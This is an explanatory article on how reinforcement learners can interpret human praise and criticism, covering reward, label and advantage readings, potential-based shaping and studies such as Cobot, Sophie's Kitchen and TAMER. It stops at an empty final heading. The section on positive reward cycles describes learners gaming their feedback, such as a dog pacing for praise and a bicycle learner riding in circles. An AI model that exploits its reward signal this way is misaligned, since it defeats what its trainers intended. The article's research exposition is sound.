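# Human feedback to reinforcement learners: teaching signal or reward?

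## What a reward is, and three ways to read a person's feedback

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical scores. Usually a programmer writes the scoring rule in advance, such as a point for winning the game and a small penalty for every second spent. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also tried getting the scores from a person who watches the program act and praises or criticises it by pressing a key, moving a slider or speaking. The person is called the trainer, the program is the learner, and the praise or criticism is evaluative feedback. Much of the method's appeal is that the trainer needs no programming skill.

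Whoever designs the learner has to decide what the praise means. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) separate the task objective, which the trainer has in mind and the learner never sees, from the learning objective, which the designer builds into the learner. A learner can achieve its learning objective perfectly and still fail the task, so the decision matters to anyone who trains a system, such as a robot or a chat assistant, on human judgements. The same praise from the same person trains a dog to walk into its house under one design and to pace up and down outside under another.

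### Reward, value and advantage

Suppose that dog is on a straight garden path of four tiles, numbered 1 to 4, with the house just beyond tile 4. The dog's *state* is the tile it stands on. Its *actions* are a step forward and a step back (on tile 1, forward only). A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state. The *target policy* is the one the trainer wants the dog to end up with, here stepping forward on every tile.

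A *reward* is a number that the learner receives after each action and tries to accumulate over time. Suppose a programmer sets it at −1 for every step until the dog is indoors. A dog that walks straight in collects a total of −4, and any detour lowers the total, so a learner that maximises reward will find the straight walk without anyone describing it.

Most learners weigh later rewards less than earlier ones. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that fixes how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now, so that the learner maximises

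r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps later counts for 0.729 of its full value. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value. At γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, which gives a *myopic learner* that picks the action with the best predicted immediate signal. Knox and Stone note that programmers who write the reward themselves rarely set γ below 0.9. The sums below use γ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

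Three further quantities describe how well a learner is doing. The *state value* V(s) is the total reward it can expect from state s if it keeps to its current policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage function measures whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*).

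Two dogs illustrate that comparison. The steady dog always walks forward. The wavering dog does the same, except on tile 3, where it is equally likely to step forward or back. From tile 3, the steady dog needs two more steps to reach the house, so V = −2. The wavering dog needs four on average, so V = −4. A side path from tile 3 also reaches the house in three steps, one more than the direct route, but neither dog normally takes it.

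| Action on tile 3 | Wavering dog: Q | Wavering dog: advantage | Steady dog: Q | Steady dog: advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Side path | −3 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Back | −6 | −2 | −4 | −2 |

The step forward is worth the same to both dogs, but its advantage is +2 for the wavering dog and 0 for the steady one, because the steady dog would have taken it anyway. The side path has a positive advantage for the wavering dog, because it is better than what that dog usually does, but a negative advantage for the steady dog, which already does better.

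The sign of an advantage can also differ from the sign of the reward. In a worked example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone that serves mobile users has an expected total reward of 4.2 from its current position. Staying put brings 4.0, which is positive, but the advantage of staying put is −0.2, so a learner that updates on advantages will stay put less often.

### What "good dog" could mean

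Now suppose a trainer takes the programmer's place. When the dog on tile 3 steps forward, the trainer says "good dog" and the computer records +1. Researchers have interpreted that number in three different ways and built learners based on each.

One reading is that the +1 is a reward, a quantity to accumulate. The learner then scores each action by the feedback it brings immediately plus the discounted feedback it can collect afterwards, and picks the action with the highest total. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a person in place of the scoring rule. It is attractive because, as Knox and Stone point out, a far-sighted learner can learn a goal as well as a list of moves. If someone blocks the path, a dog that has learned that being indoors brings reward can look for another way round.

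On another reading the +1 is a label that marks the action as correct under the target policy. There is nothing to collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, call this action-signalling and write it as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence:

P(target policy | history) ∝ P(target policy) × the product, over all steps so far, of P(feedback | state, action, target policy)

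Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the trainer wants it in the house or away from it, and that the trainer praises correct actions nine times in ten and wrong ones one time in ten. One "good dog" for a step toward the house raises the probability of the first guess from 50% to 90%, and another raises it to almost 99%. The learner then does whatever is most likely to be correct. Further praise makes it more confident in its guess, but does not make that step more attractive than going through the door.

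Ho and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a two-year-old who gets candy from their parents after using the toilet successfully for the first time. The child might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. The parents presumably hope the child will instead infer from the candy that using the toilet is the right thing to do.

The remaining possibility is that "good dog" means "that was better than what you usually do." *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) proposes the advantage as a model of this kind of feedback. The learner makes praised actions more probable and criticised actions less probable, in proportion to the size of the feedback, and leaves its policy unchanged when the trainer is silent. Under this model, with the values in the table above, a consistent trainer's praise for the step forward will start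 at +2 and fade to nothing as the dog adopts it, and praise for the side path will turn into criticism. Such feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that the same action in the same state gets a different response when the learner's habits change. The trainer cannot see the learner's policy directly, so in practice the trainer compares the action with what they have watched the learner do.

The label and improvement readings are easy to confuse because both treat praise as a comment on behaviour, but they lead the learner to treat the side path differently. A learner that interprets the early praise as a permanent label will infer that the side path is part of the target policy, and later criticism will seem to contradict the praise. If the learner instead interprets the praise as a comment on improvement, it will take the side path for a while and then stop, as the trainer intended.

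Reward and label can't be told apart when the learner makes only one decision. Ho and colleagues observe that if the whole task is to press one of several levers once, the outcome doesn't show whether the feedback worked as an incentive or as a signal. The lever that brings the most reward is also the lever marked correct. We can distinguish them only in a sequence of actions, where one step puts the learner in a position to earn the next signal.

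### Positive reward cycles

Suppose the trainer gives the dog +1 for each step towards the house, 0 for each step back, and +5 for entering. These numbers seem sensible because every correct action gets a positive number, the final one gets the largest, and wrong actions get 0.

A learner that treats feedback as labels walks straight in, because forward is the only action the trainer ever praises. A learner that treats it as comments on improvement does the same, because forward steps keep gaining probability and steps back never do. A myopic learner also walks in, because forward earns +1 instead of 0 on each of the first three tiles and +5 instead of 0 at the door.

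The learner that accumulates feedback stays outside. Walking straight in gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 8 and ends the walk. Pacing between tiles 1 and 2 gives +1 on every other step, so the total passes 8 on the seventeenth step and grows as long as the dog keeps pacing. A time limit does not fix this. With six steps available instead of four, the dog does best by going back once before walking in, for a total of 9.

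Such a pattern is called a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of actions that returns to the starting state and whose feedback sums to more than zero. Here the sum is positive because the trainer rewarded progress but did not penalise undoing it, so a reward maximiser repeats the loop.

Discounting can hide the problem. From tile 4, the dog can enter now for 5, or step back, step forward and then enter, for 0 + γ + 5γ². The detour wins once γ exceeds about 0.905. Below that, delaying the +5 loses more than the extra +1 adds, and the dog goes in. So the same feedback teaches the task at γ = 0.9 and fails at 0.95, both ordinary settings. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues give a stricter definition that accounts for this, in which a loop counts only if it departs from the target policy and yields more discounted reward than following that policy would. Such a loop provably prevents the feedback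 from teaching the target policy, however long the learner practises, because a reward maximiser settles on the policy with the highest total and the loop means that the target policy does not have it.

A trainer who notices the pacing can stop it by withholding praise until the dog is indoors, or by scolding backward steps hard enough to cancel the gain from pacing. But withholding praise works poorly for a dog that reads feedback as labels. That dog gets no feedback on tiles 1 to 3, and one "good dog" at the door gives it almost no evidence about how it should have got there.

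### Added signals that do no harm

Programmers had the same problem even without a human trainer. When the true reward comes only at the end of a long task, they often add extra rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard cautionary example, from 1998, of a learner on a bicycle. Its programmers rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it rode in circles to keep collecting those rewards.

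Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. Give every state a number Φ, its potential. On each step, add to the task reward

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The policies that were best for the original task remain best whatever the potentials are. Ng and colleagues also proved that an added signal of any other form can make a bad policy the best one in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma sets out conditions for the first result: the potentials must stay fixed during learning, and in a task that ends, the final state is usually given a potential of zero.

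For the dog, let the potential be minus the number of steps left, so that tiles 1 to 4 have −4, −3, −2 and −1 and the house has 0. With γ = 1, each step forward then earns +1 and each step back earns −1. The intermediate potentials cancel along any walk, so the sum is the potential of the last state minus that of the first. A loop ends where it starts, so its sum is zero, and a step back must lose exactly what the step forward earned.

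With discounting, the signals round a loop no longer cancel. At γ = 0.9, the step from tile 3 to tile 4 earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and the step back earns −0.8, so the discounted loop comes to 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = +0.38. Pacing still earns the dog no more than walking straight in, because the added signals from tile 3 onwards total 2 either way, even if it paces for ever. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that loops earn nothing under this scheme. A single step or a whole loop can carry a positive signal, but the potentials rule out any gain over the alternatives.

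Potential-based shaping is linked to the improvement reading. Schulman and colleagues show that this shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, because it shifts Q and V in a given state by the same amount. They also show that if the potential is the state value V, the shaped reward r + γV(next state) − V(current state) averages out to the advantage. So if a trainer could report exact advantages, always measured against the same policy, the feedback would create no profitable loop, even for a learner that accumulates it. In the table, the wavering dog loses 2 when it steps back from tile 3 and earns 0 when it returns from tile 2, because it always steps forward from there.

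Ordinary praise does not follow the rule. People praise a learner for a step forward, but they respond to a step back with silence or with a rebuke too mild to cancel the praise. The learner can then gain reward by repeating the two steps. Knox and Stone found that real trainers create such positive reward cycles, as did Ho and colleagues.

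## Sophie's Kitchen: trainers use the reward button to give guidance

Cobot was an early program that took its reward from ordinary people. It ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users type speech and gestures to one another. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions, such as suggesting a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game known as a roll call, or keeping quiet. Users could reward or punish it at any time, and it also counted a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak criticism. It credited each signal to its latest action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones, as a reinforcement learner does with any reward. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues gave it a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, so that a few keen trainers could not dictate its behaviour to everyone (*Cobot in LambdaMOO*, 2006).

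*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports that over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, about 5%. One user, called M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls. Cobot's policy for M came to choose a roll call with probability 0.99. But M gave less feedback as Cobot learned, and the average reward from all users fell too. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations: novelty wears off, and satisfied users see no need to keep praising.

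Average reward is the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, and Cobot's fell while it learned what M wanted. M's praise may have faded because M was commenting on improvement, but M may also have grown bored or been content, and we can't tell which from these records.

### Baking a cake with a slider

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) looked more closely at what people try to communicate through a reward signal. It used a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which the player trains Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), a doctoral thesis, describes the game in detail. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use it on another object. She has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer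 the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. One correct sequence listed in the thesis takes 28 actions. Sophie loses 1 point for some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, and these end the attempt. She loses 0.04 points for every other step that doesn't reach the goal.

Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the action value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step it adjusts the estimate for the action just taken:

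Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α is 0.3, so the estimate moves 30% of the way towards the new evidence. The reward r includes whatever the player has sent. Sophie then chooses its next action at random, favouring those with higher estimates. The discount factor γ is 0.75, so at the first step, a reward due on the 28th counts for less than a thousandth of its value, and the player's signals along the way matter a great deal.

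Players sent a reward signal by dragging the mouse up for a positive value or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to +1. They could also attach a signal to a particular object by clicking on it. The game recorded these object signals to show what people meant by them, but the learning algorithm treated them like any other reward.

Eighteen people played. According to their instructions, they could not tell Sophie what to do or act on its behalf, but they could send feedback messages. Clicking on an object would mean "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about".

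### Praise for objects Sophie had not used

Object signals meant as feedback should concern the object Sophie has just handled, but for 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half did. Several said in interviews that they had been indicating what Sophie should use next.

Thomaz then looked for a case that would be hard to explain as feedback, and chose positive signals for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Both objects start on the shelf, and baking the cake gives no sensible reason to put them back empty, so Sophie has done nothing with them that deserves praise. Fifteen of the 18 players sent such a signal.

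This is anticipatory guidance, and Q-learning credits it to the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf for no reason, and the player clicks on the bowl and sends +1 to mean "take that next". The algorithm credits the +1 to putting the flour back. If all the estimates started at zero, the estimate for that action rises to about 0.3, and the estimate for picking up the bowl doesn't change. Reading the +1 as a label or as a comment on improvement would not help, because both readings also assume that the signal is about something the learner has already done.

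The players also gave more praise than blame. On average, 69.8% of a player's signals were positive. Sophie's improvement might explain some of this, but most players already did so in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some told Thomaz they thought positive feedback would work better. Thomaz suggests that people treated Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement.

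The players may have been praising improvement, which would earn a clumsy beginner praise for middling moves, but encouragement seems the simpler explanation for why they praised more often than they criticized. Exact advantages average out to zero over the actions a policy picks, as with the wavering dog's +2 and −2 on tile 3, so a trainer who reported them faithfully would give as much blame as praise in total. The figures from the kitchen are counts, so frequent mild praise and rare harsh criticism could still balance. Knox and Stone later examined the balance of praise and blame across 46 trainers.

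Players averaged 0.77 feedback signals per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz had expected it to fall, based on Cobot's history. Many players said they sent more feedback once they concluded that it was helping. Many also tried attaching signals to objects early on, but stopped because this "did not seem to be working". These object signals indeed had no effect on what Sophie learned.

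The rise in feedback doesn't contradict the decline that Isbell and colleagues saw. Cobot's users gave feedback over months to a program that already behaved as some of them wished, while Sophie's players had a single session and had not yet finished the cake. In both cases the amount of feedback depended on what people believed about the learner, which a fixed reward function does not account for.

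### Did the game invite the guidance?

The game's design gives some reason to doubt the figure of 15 out of 18. The instructions ruled out commands, so a player who wanted Sophie to take the bowl had no proper way to tell her. The game also let players point at things by clicking on them, and the suggested meaning of a click, "this is what I'm talking about", fits a request as naturally as a comment. Some of the clicks may have been people trying out the controls. The figure also counts everyone who sent such a signal, however rarely, so it doesn't show what share of the praise was guidance.

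Still, the instructions described the messages as feedback, and several players volunteered in interviews that they had meant something else, so it is unlikely that all of the guidance was accidental. Players probably did want to steer the learner, though the interface partly affected how often they did so. With a plain good/bad button and nothing to point at, people might steer less, or they might steer just as much in ways researchers couldn't detect.

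A cleaner test would keep the object signals, give players a separate way to make requests, and measure whether they stopped praising the empty bowl. The follow-up experiment added a separate way to make requests but removed the object signals, so it could not show whether that praise would stop.

### Guidance, undo and gaze

In the redesigned game, a right-click draws a yellow square around an object, and the new instructions compare this to telling Sophie "Pay attention to this!" Sophie waits 1.5 seconds before each action. If the player marks an object during that time, Sophie picks at random among the available actions that involve that object. Otherwise, Sophie chooses as before. The slider is now only for feedback on what Sophie has done.

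Thomaz first trained 20 agents herself on a simplified task to test the best case, ten with guidance and ten without, using the same feedback routine each time. She then recruited new players for the guidance version and compared them with a group who had only the slider. Her statistical tests imply that the two groups had 28 players in total. The table gives averages per training session.

| Measure | Thomaz, feedback only | Thomaz, with guidance | Players, feedback only | Players, with guidance |
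| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368.0 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failures before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

With guidance, the players' agents needed 55% fewer actions and visited half as many states. They also spent 72.4% of their time on or near an efficient route to the cake, compared with 60.3% without guidance.

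These effects are large, but they don't establish what the original players meant. A right-click narrows Sophie's choice to a few relevant actions, which would speed up learning even if nobody had ever tried to steer with the slider. The trainer's time also falls less than the number of actions does, because the 1.5-second pauses alone add about nine minutes over 368 actions.

Trainers' tendency to praise led to another redesign. If people use positive signals partly as encouragement, a negative signal is better evidence about a particular action, and it often means the learner should go back and try something else. Thomaz therefore made Sophie respond to negative feedback by undoing its last action where possible, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. Ordinary Q-learning would only lower the action's estimated value and carry on from the new state. In an experiment with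 human trainers, Thomaz found that the undo response made learning more efficient and more robust.

Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article on teachable robots, summarised by MacQuarrie (2012), tested the encouragement explanation more directly by giving players a separate button for motivating the agent. Those players used the feedback channel less for encouragement, so at least part of the surplus praise was probably not a judgement of the preceding action.

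The remaining change made Sophie look at the objects it might use next before choosing an action, which shows the player how undecided it is. Compared with players who could give guidance but didn't see the gaze, players who saw it gave less guidance when Sophie had few actions to choose from and more when it had many. The published categories for few and many actions overlap at three. This result does not by itself show that training went faster. But it supports the earlier finding that trainers adapt to what they think the learner understands, and it suggests that a designer can improve the teaching by making what the learner understands easier to see.

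### The same method on a physical robot

*Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Suay and Chernova, 2011) tested the guidance method on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which learned to sort magnetic objects into two cups. The trainer watched through a webcam, sent positive or negative feedback, and could click on one of five regions of the image to restrict the robot's next action.

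Sophie's way of choosing actions was too slow for this robot, taking over 80 minutes even on the simpler version of the task. Suay and Chernova replaced it with a rule that usually takes the action with the highest estimate and explores at random less often over time. They compared training with and without guidance on versions of the task with 360 and 6,480 states, averaging three runs in each condition.

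Guidance cut the training time from 18 minutes to 14 on the small version and from 55 to 31 on the large one. Suay and Chernova conclude that guidance helps more as the number of states grows. The training times fit that conclusion, but the number of states the robot visited fell by about half on the small version (from 22 to 11) and by only 38% on the large one (from 69 to 43). With three runs per condition, neither comparison is strong evidence.

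One experimenter did all the training on a fixed schedule, giving feedback after each of the first 20 actions, then only after a mistake and for the five actions following it. The experiment therefore confirms that guidance helps a learner, but does not test whether untrained people would offer it unprompted. It also shows how much the balance of praise and blame can depend on the learner. Under the same schedule, the rewards summed to −45 and −75 on the two versions without guidance, and to +17 and +58 with it, because the guided robot made fewer mistakes for the trainer to punish.

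## TAMER: predict the trainer's judgement and act on it at once

Knox and Stone (2008) proposed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a learner that predicts how the trainer would judge each currently available action and takes the one with the best prediction. Unlike Cobot and Sophie, it does not add up the signals people send it.

### Why look no further than the next signal

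In checkers, a reinforcement learner usually gets its reward only when the game ends, and has to work out which of its many moves deserved it (the credit assignment problem). A person watching can criticise a bad move straight away, even if it costs no piece yet, because they can see where it leads. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, use this example to argue that feedback already reflects an action's long-term effects. If so, the learner doesn't need to look ahead itself.

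The task then becomes supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. Each example pairs a state and an action with the feedback the trainer gave. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, write the trainer's feedback as a function H(s, a) and the learner's estimate of it as Ĥ(s, a). The learner picks the action with the highest Ĥ, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. The estimate can be far from the true numbers as long as it puts the actions in each state in the right order:

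Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

This is close to reading "good dog" as a label, but the size of the signal still matters. If the trainer usually gives +2 for one action and +1 for another, the learner always takes the first, although the trainer praised both. Bahrpeyma classes TAMER as reward replacement because predicted feedback takes the place of the task reward.

Like any myopic learner, a dog trained this way has no reason to pace up and down the garden path to collect more praise. But if someone blocks the path, the dog can find another way only if its model happens to predict praise for the right steps. Knox and Stone later tested learners that maximise predicted praise over the long run.

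### The algorithm

On each time step, the learner does the following:

1. It reads h, the total feedback since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, it computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action it has just taken, and adjusts its model to reduce that error.
3. If h is zero, it leaves the model alone.
4. It observes the new state, predicts the feedback for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

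In Knox and Stone's experiments the model is linear. It describes an action by a list of numbers called features, f₁, f₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. The update in step 2 is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × fᵢ

where α is a small step size. In the puzzle game Tetris, where the player stacks falling pieces to complete horizontal lines, the features describe how a placement changes the board, for instance how many covered holes it adds. Suppose a placement adds one hole, the model predicts 0 and the trainer sends −1. With α at 0.01, the weight on holes falls by 0.01. Every placement that adds a hole now has a slightly lower prediction, even on boards the trainer has never seen.

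TAMER deliberately skips the update when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have left satisfied. An ordinary reinforcement learner would record a reward of zero, and its estimate of a good action's value would fall whenever the trainer looked away.

The learner also never tries actions at random. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps criticising that action until the judgement the learner predicts for it drops below that of some alternative. Knox and Stone found that this gave enough variety for their tasks, but it fails to find good actions the trainer doesn't know about.

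Turning an ordinary reinforcement learner into a TAMER agent takes little programming. Knox and Stone's online supplement explains how to convert Sarsa, a standard algorithm that resembles Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action it actually takes next. The main changes are to set the discount factor to 0, always choose the action with the highest estimated value, replace reward with human feedback, and skip the update when there is no feedback.

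### Which action did the trainer mean?

In Tetris, the trainer has time to judge one placement while the next piece falls. When actions come several times a second, the learner has already taken more of them by the time a signal arrives. Knox and Stone assume that each signal is aimed at one recent step, and give each step credit equal to the probability that it was the target, based on an assumed distribution of reaction times.

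For a simulated car that acted about every 0.15 seconds, they assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The latest four steps then share the credit like this:

| Time before the signal | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 second window | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.15 s | none | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

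Suppose the trainer sends +1 and the model had predicted 0.4 for each step. The credit-weighted prediction is also 0.4, so the error is 0.6. If each step had its own weight and α were 0.1, the prediction for the step with credit 0.25 would rise by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.015, and the predictions for the two older steps would rise by 0.0225 each. The prediction for the newest step would not change, because it happened too recently for the trainer to have reacted to it.

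Knox and colleagues suggested a more realistic curve, a gamma distribution that rises quickly and tails off. They fitted it roughly to the reaction times of people who searched a display and pressed a button. Either curve assigns credit only to past actions. They suspected that this was incomplete, since an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake is responding to what the dog is about to do. They cite the praise for Sophie's empty bowl as evidence that trainers do the same.

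### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris learners. Five had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had no background in computer science. The first two runs were practice, and the results come from the third. Knox and Stone compare these learners with published programs that learned from the game's score alone.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
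| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned to play a decent game far sooner than the other methods, but the best of them eventually played thousands of times better. TAMER's peak was low partly because people stopped teaching. Feedback fell steeply after the third game, and most trainers gave none after the fifth, saying they didn't think the learner could improve further. Knox and Stone also blame the small fixed updates and suspect that a linear model may be too simple to capture the trainer's feedback.

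The other task, Mountain Car, is a stricter test of the argument about foresight. A car between two steep hills has to reach the top of one, but it must rock back and forth to build up speed, so a good trainer has to praise it for driving away from the goal. Nineteen people each trained three cars for 20 episodes, and Knox and Stone discarded each person's first car as practice. They compared the rest with two Sarsa learners, one tuned for total score after 3 episodes and the other for total score after 20.

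On average, the TAMER cars reached the goal faster throughout than the Sarsa learner tuned for 3 episodes. They beat the Sarsa learner tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes and roughly matched it afterwards. With the five worst trainers, the cars did somewhat worse than the 20-episode learner. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. The comparison arguably favours Sarsa, because its learning curve leaves out the fifty or more rounds of trials used for tuning.

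These results show that people can train such a learner quickly, but they are weaker evidence about how people teach without instruction. According to the supplement, the Tetris trainers received strategic advice, such as to praise less and criticise more until a missing behaviour appeared, then reward it heavily. The Mountain Car instructions warned against feedback on an action that "you anticipate but has not occurred," which ruled out the guidance Sophie's players gave freely. The Mountain Car trainers also practised driving the car until they knew what a near-optimal run looked like before they began training.

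### A moving target

TAMER models H as a fixed function of state and action, though its inventors doubted from the start that it was fixed. Knox and Stone wrote in 2008 that trainers raise their standards as performance improves. A year later, Knox and colleagues gave the example of someone training a dog to touch a circle on a wall. The trainer first praises the dog for approaching the wall, then only for touching it, and later only for touching it higher up. "Improvement is rewarded, not absolute quality of performance," they wrote. They offered this as a conjecture, based mainly on the decline in the feedback Cobot received.

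Their remedy was a model that gives recent feedback more weight. The update rule above does this, since each new signal moves the estimate slightly towards its own value and reduces the weight of older signals. But it does so slowly. With α at 0.01 and a single feature equal to 1, an old estimate keeps 61% of its weight after 50 new signals.

A faster update would not remove the problem, because old praise fades only for actions that the learner repeats. The trainer of the wavering dog on tile 3, for example, initially gives +2 for a step forward and +1 for the side path. As the dog improves, the trainer expects more of it and reduces the praise for going forward to, say, +0.5, and the model's estimate for that step falls too. The estimate for the side path is still +1, because the dog hasn't been that way lately. So the dog takes the side path, although the trainer now prefers the step forward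 more strongly than ever. Scolding will correct this. MacGlashan and colleagues later reported this kind of unlearning on a robot.

The underlying problem is that Ĥ has no input for how the learner usually behaves. Giving recent signals more weight lets the model follow a changing standard, but the model still doesn't represent what changed it. The Tetris experiment was unlikely to show this problem, because most trainers stopped giving feedback halfway through and the learner's policy stopped changing. Knox and Stone note that they base their claim that TAMER does not unlearn in Tetris on training by one of them, and not necessarily on training by the nine trainers.

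### More feedback did not mean better learning

If trainers tire of giving feedback, a designer might try to provoke more of it. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues tested two ways the situation might change trainers' behaviour.

They first told 27 people that they were teaching a Tetris learner, and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording of one. In fact, everyone's feedback trained a learner. The groups didn't differ detectably in how often they gave feedback or how well their learners played, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures.

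Praise outnumbered criticism in Sophie's Kitchen but might have been milder, which left open whether it was also greater in total. In this study, trainers could strengthen a signal by pressing a key up to four times, and total praise exceeded total criticism in every condition, so the trainers were not reporting exact advantages.

The other experiment, with 79 people, tested whether a badly behaved learner gets more attention from its trainer. In one group, the learner always took its best action. In the second, it chose worse actions whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. In the third, it misbehaved on a schedule copied from another trainer's session, to separate the effect of bad behaviour in general from that of bad behaviour in response to neglect.

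Across the full sample, misbehaviour made no significant difference to the amount of feedback, but it did harm learning. When Knox and colleagues tested every learner without the misbehaviour, those that had been well behaved cleared significantly more lines than either of the other groups. Among only the trainers whose learners consistently cleared more than ten lines, neglect followed by misbehaviour drew more feedback than good behaviour, but only at p < 0.1 and with 10 people against 16. They call this the first causal link between misbehaviour and teacher attention, which is too strong a claim for a marginal result in a subgroup selected by an outcome that the misbehaviour itself affected.

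Results also varied greatly between trainers. In the ninth round of testing, 47 of the 79 learners cleared more than 100 lines per game, while 23 cleared one or none.

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) changed what the trainer could see without changing the learner's behaviour. They analysed data from 51 people who trained Tetris learners online for up to a week. One group saw a bar chart of the learner's uncertainty, one saw its scores in past and current games, and a control group saw neither.

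| What trainers saw | Trainers | Feedback compared with control | Final lines per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Scores | 16 | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both charts significantly increased feedback. Final scores did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that showing uncertainty does harm, but a nearly fivefold increase in feedback brought no visible benefit.

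Li and colleagues explain this with the saying "you get what you measure". Their uncertainty bar was high when the current board was unlike any that had received feedback, so trainers could lower it by giving feedback on unfamiliar boards, whether or not that feedback was useful. Trainers who saw the bar spread their feedback over a wider range of boards, including ones with stacks in the middle, which a good player avoids. The learner did not use the uncertainty value, so any effect of the bar came through the trainers. The feedback TAMER learns to predict therefore depends on the display as well as on the state and action.

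### Deep TAMER: bowling from the screen

The early learners relied on features that a programmer had chosen. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a neural network that learned from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Two successive images contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for the network to learn from a few hundred key presses. So they first trained part of the network, without human feedback, to compress the images into 100 numbers, which left only a small part to learn from the trainer.

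They also stored every feedback signal with the actions it might refer to, and trained on random samples from this store every ten steps. Trainers gave feedback only about once every 25 steps, so each signal was used in training many times.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training for ten minutes, and then trained a learner for fifteen. On average, the learners passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine finished ahead of the person who had trained them. The original TAMER, with nine trainers and the same images, learned nothing useful. Two leading reinforcement learning methods of the time also learned nothing useful in the same fifteen minutes. Bowling is hard for such methods because the score arrives long after the decisions that produced it.

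The experiment complicates the argument about foresight, however, because Warnell and colleagues found that trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the decisions that mattered. The gamma curve gives actions that old less than 2% of the credit. A flat distribution reaching back four seconds gives them more than half, and worked better in a small comparison. These trainers were largely judging results, which works if the result comes within seconds but would not help with a checkers move that loses the game twenty moves later.

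Storing old feedback also partly undermines the earlier solution to changing standards. The network learns from each new signal at once, but it keeps training on praise from the first minute, when a clumsy throw might have earned it. Fifteen minutes of bowling may have been too short for this to matter.

### Comparing judgements made seconds apart

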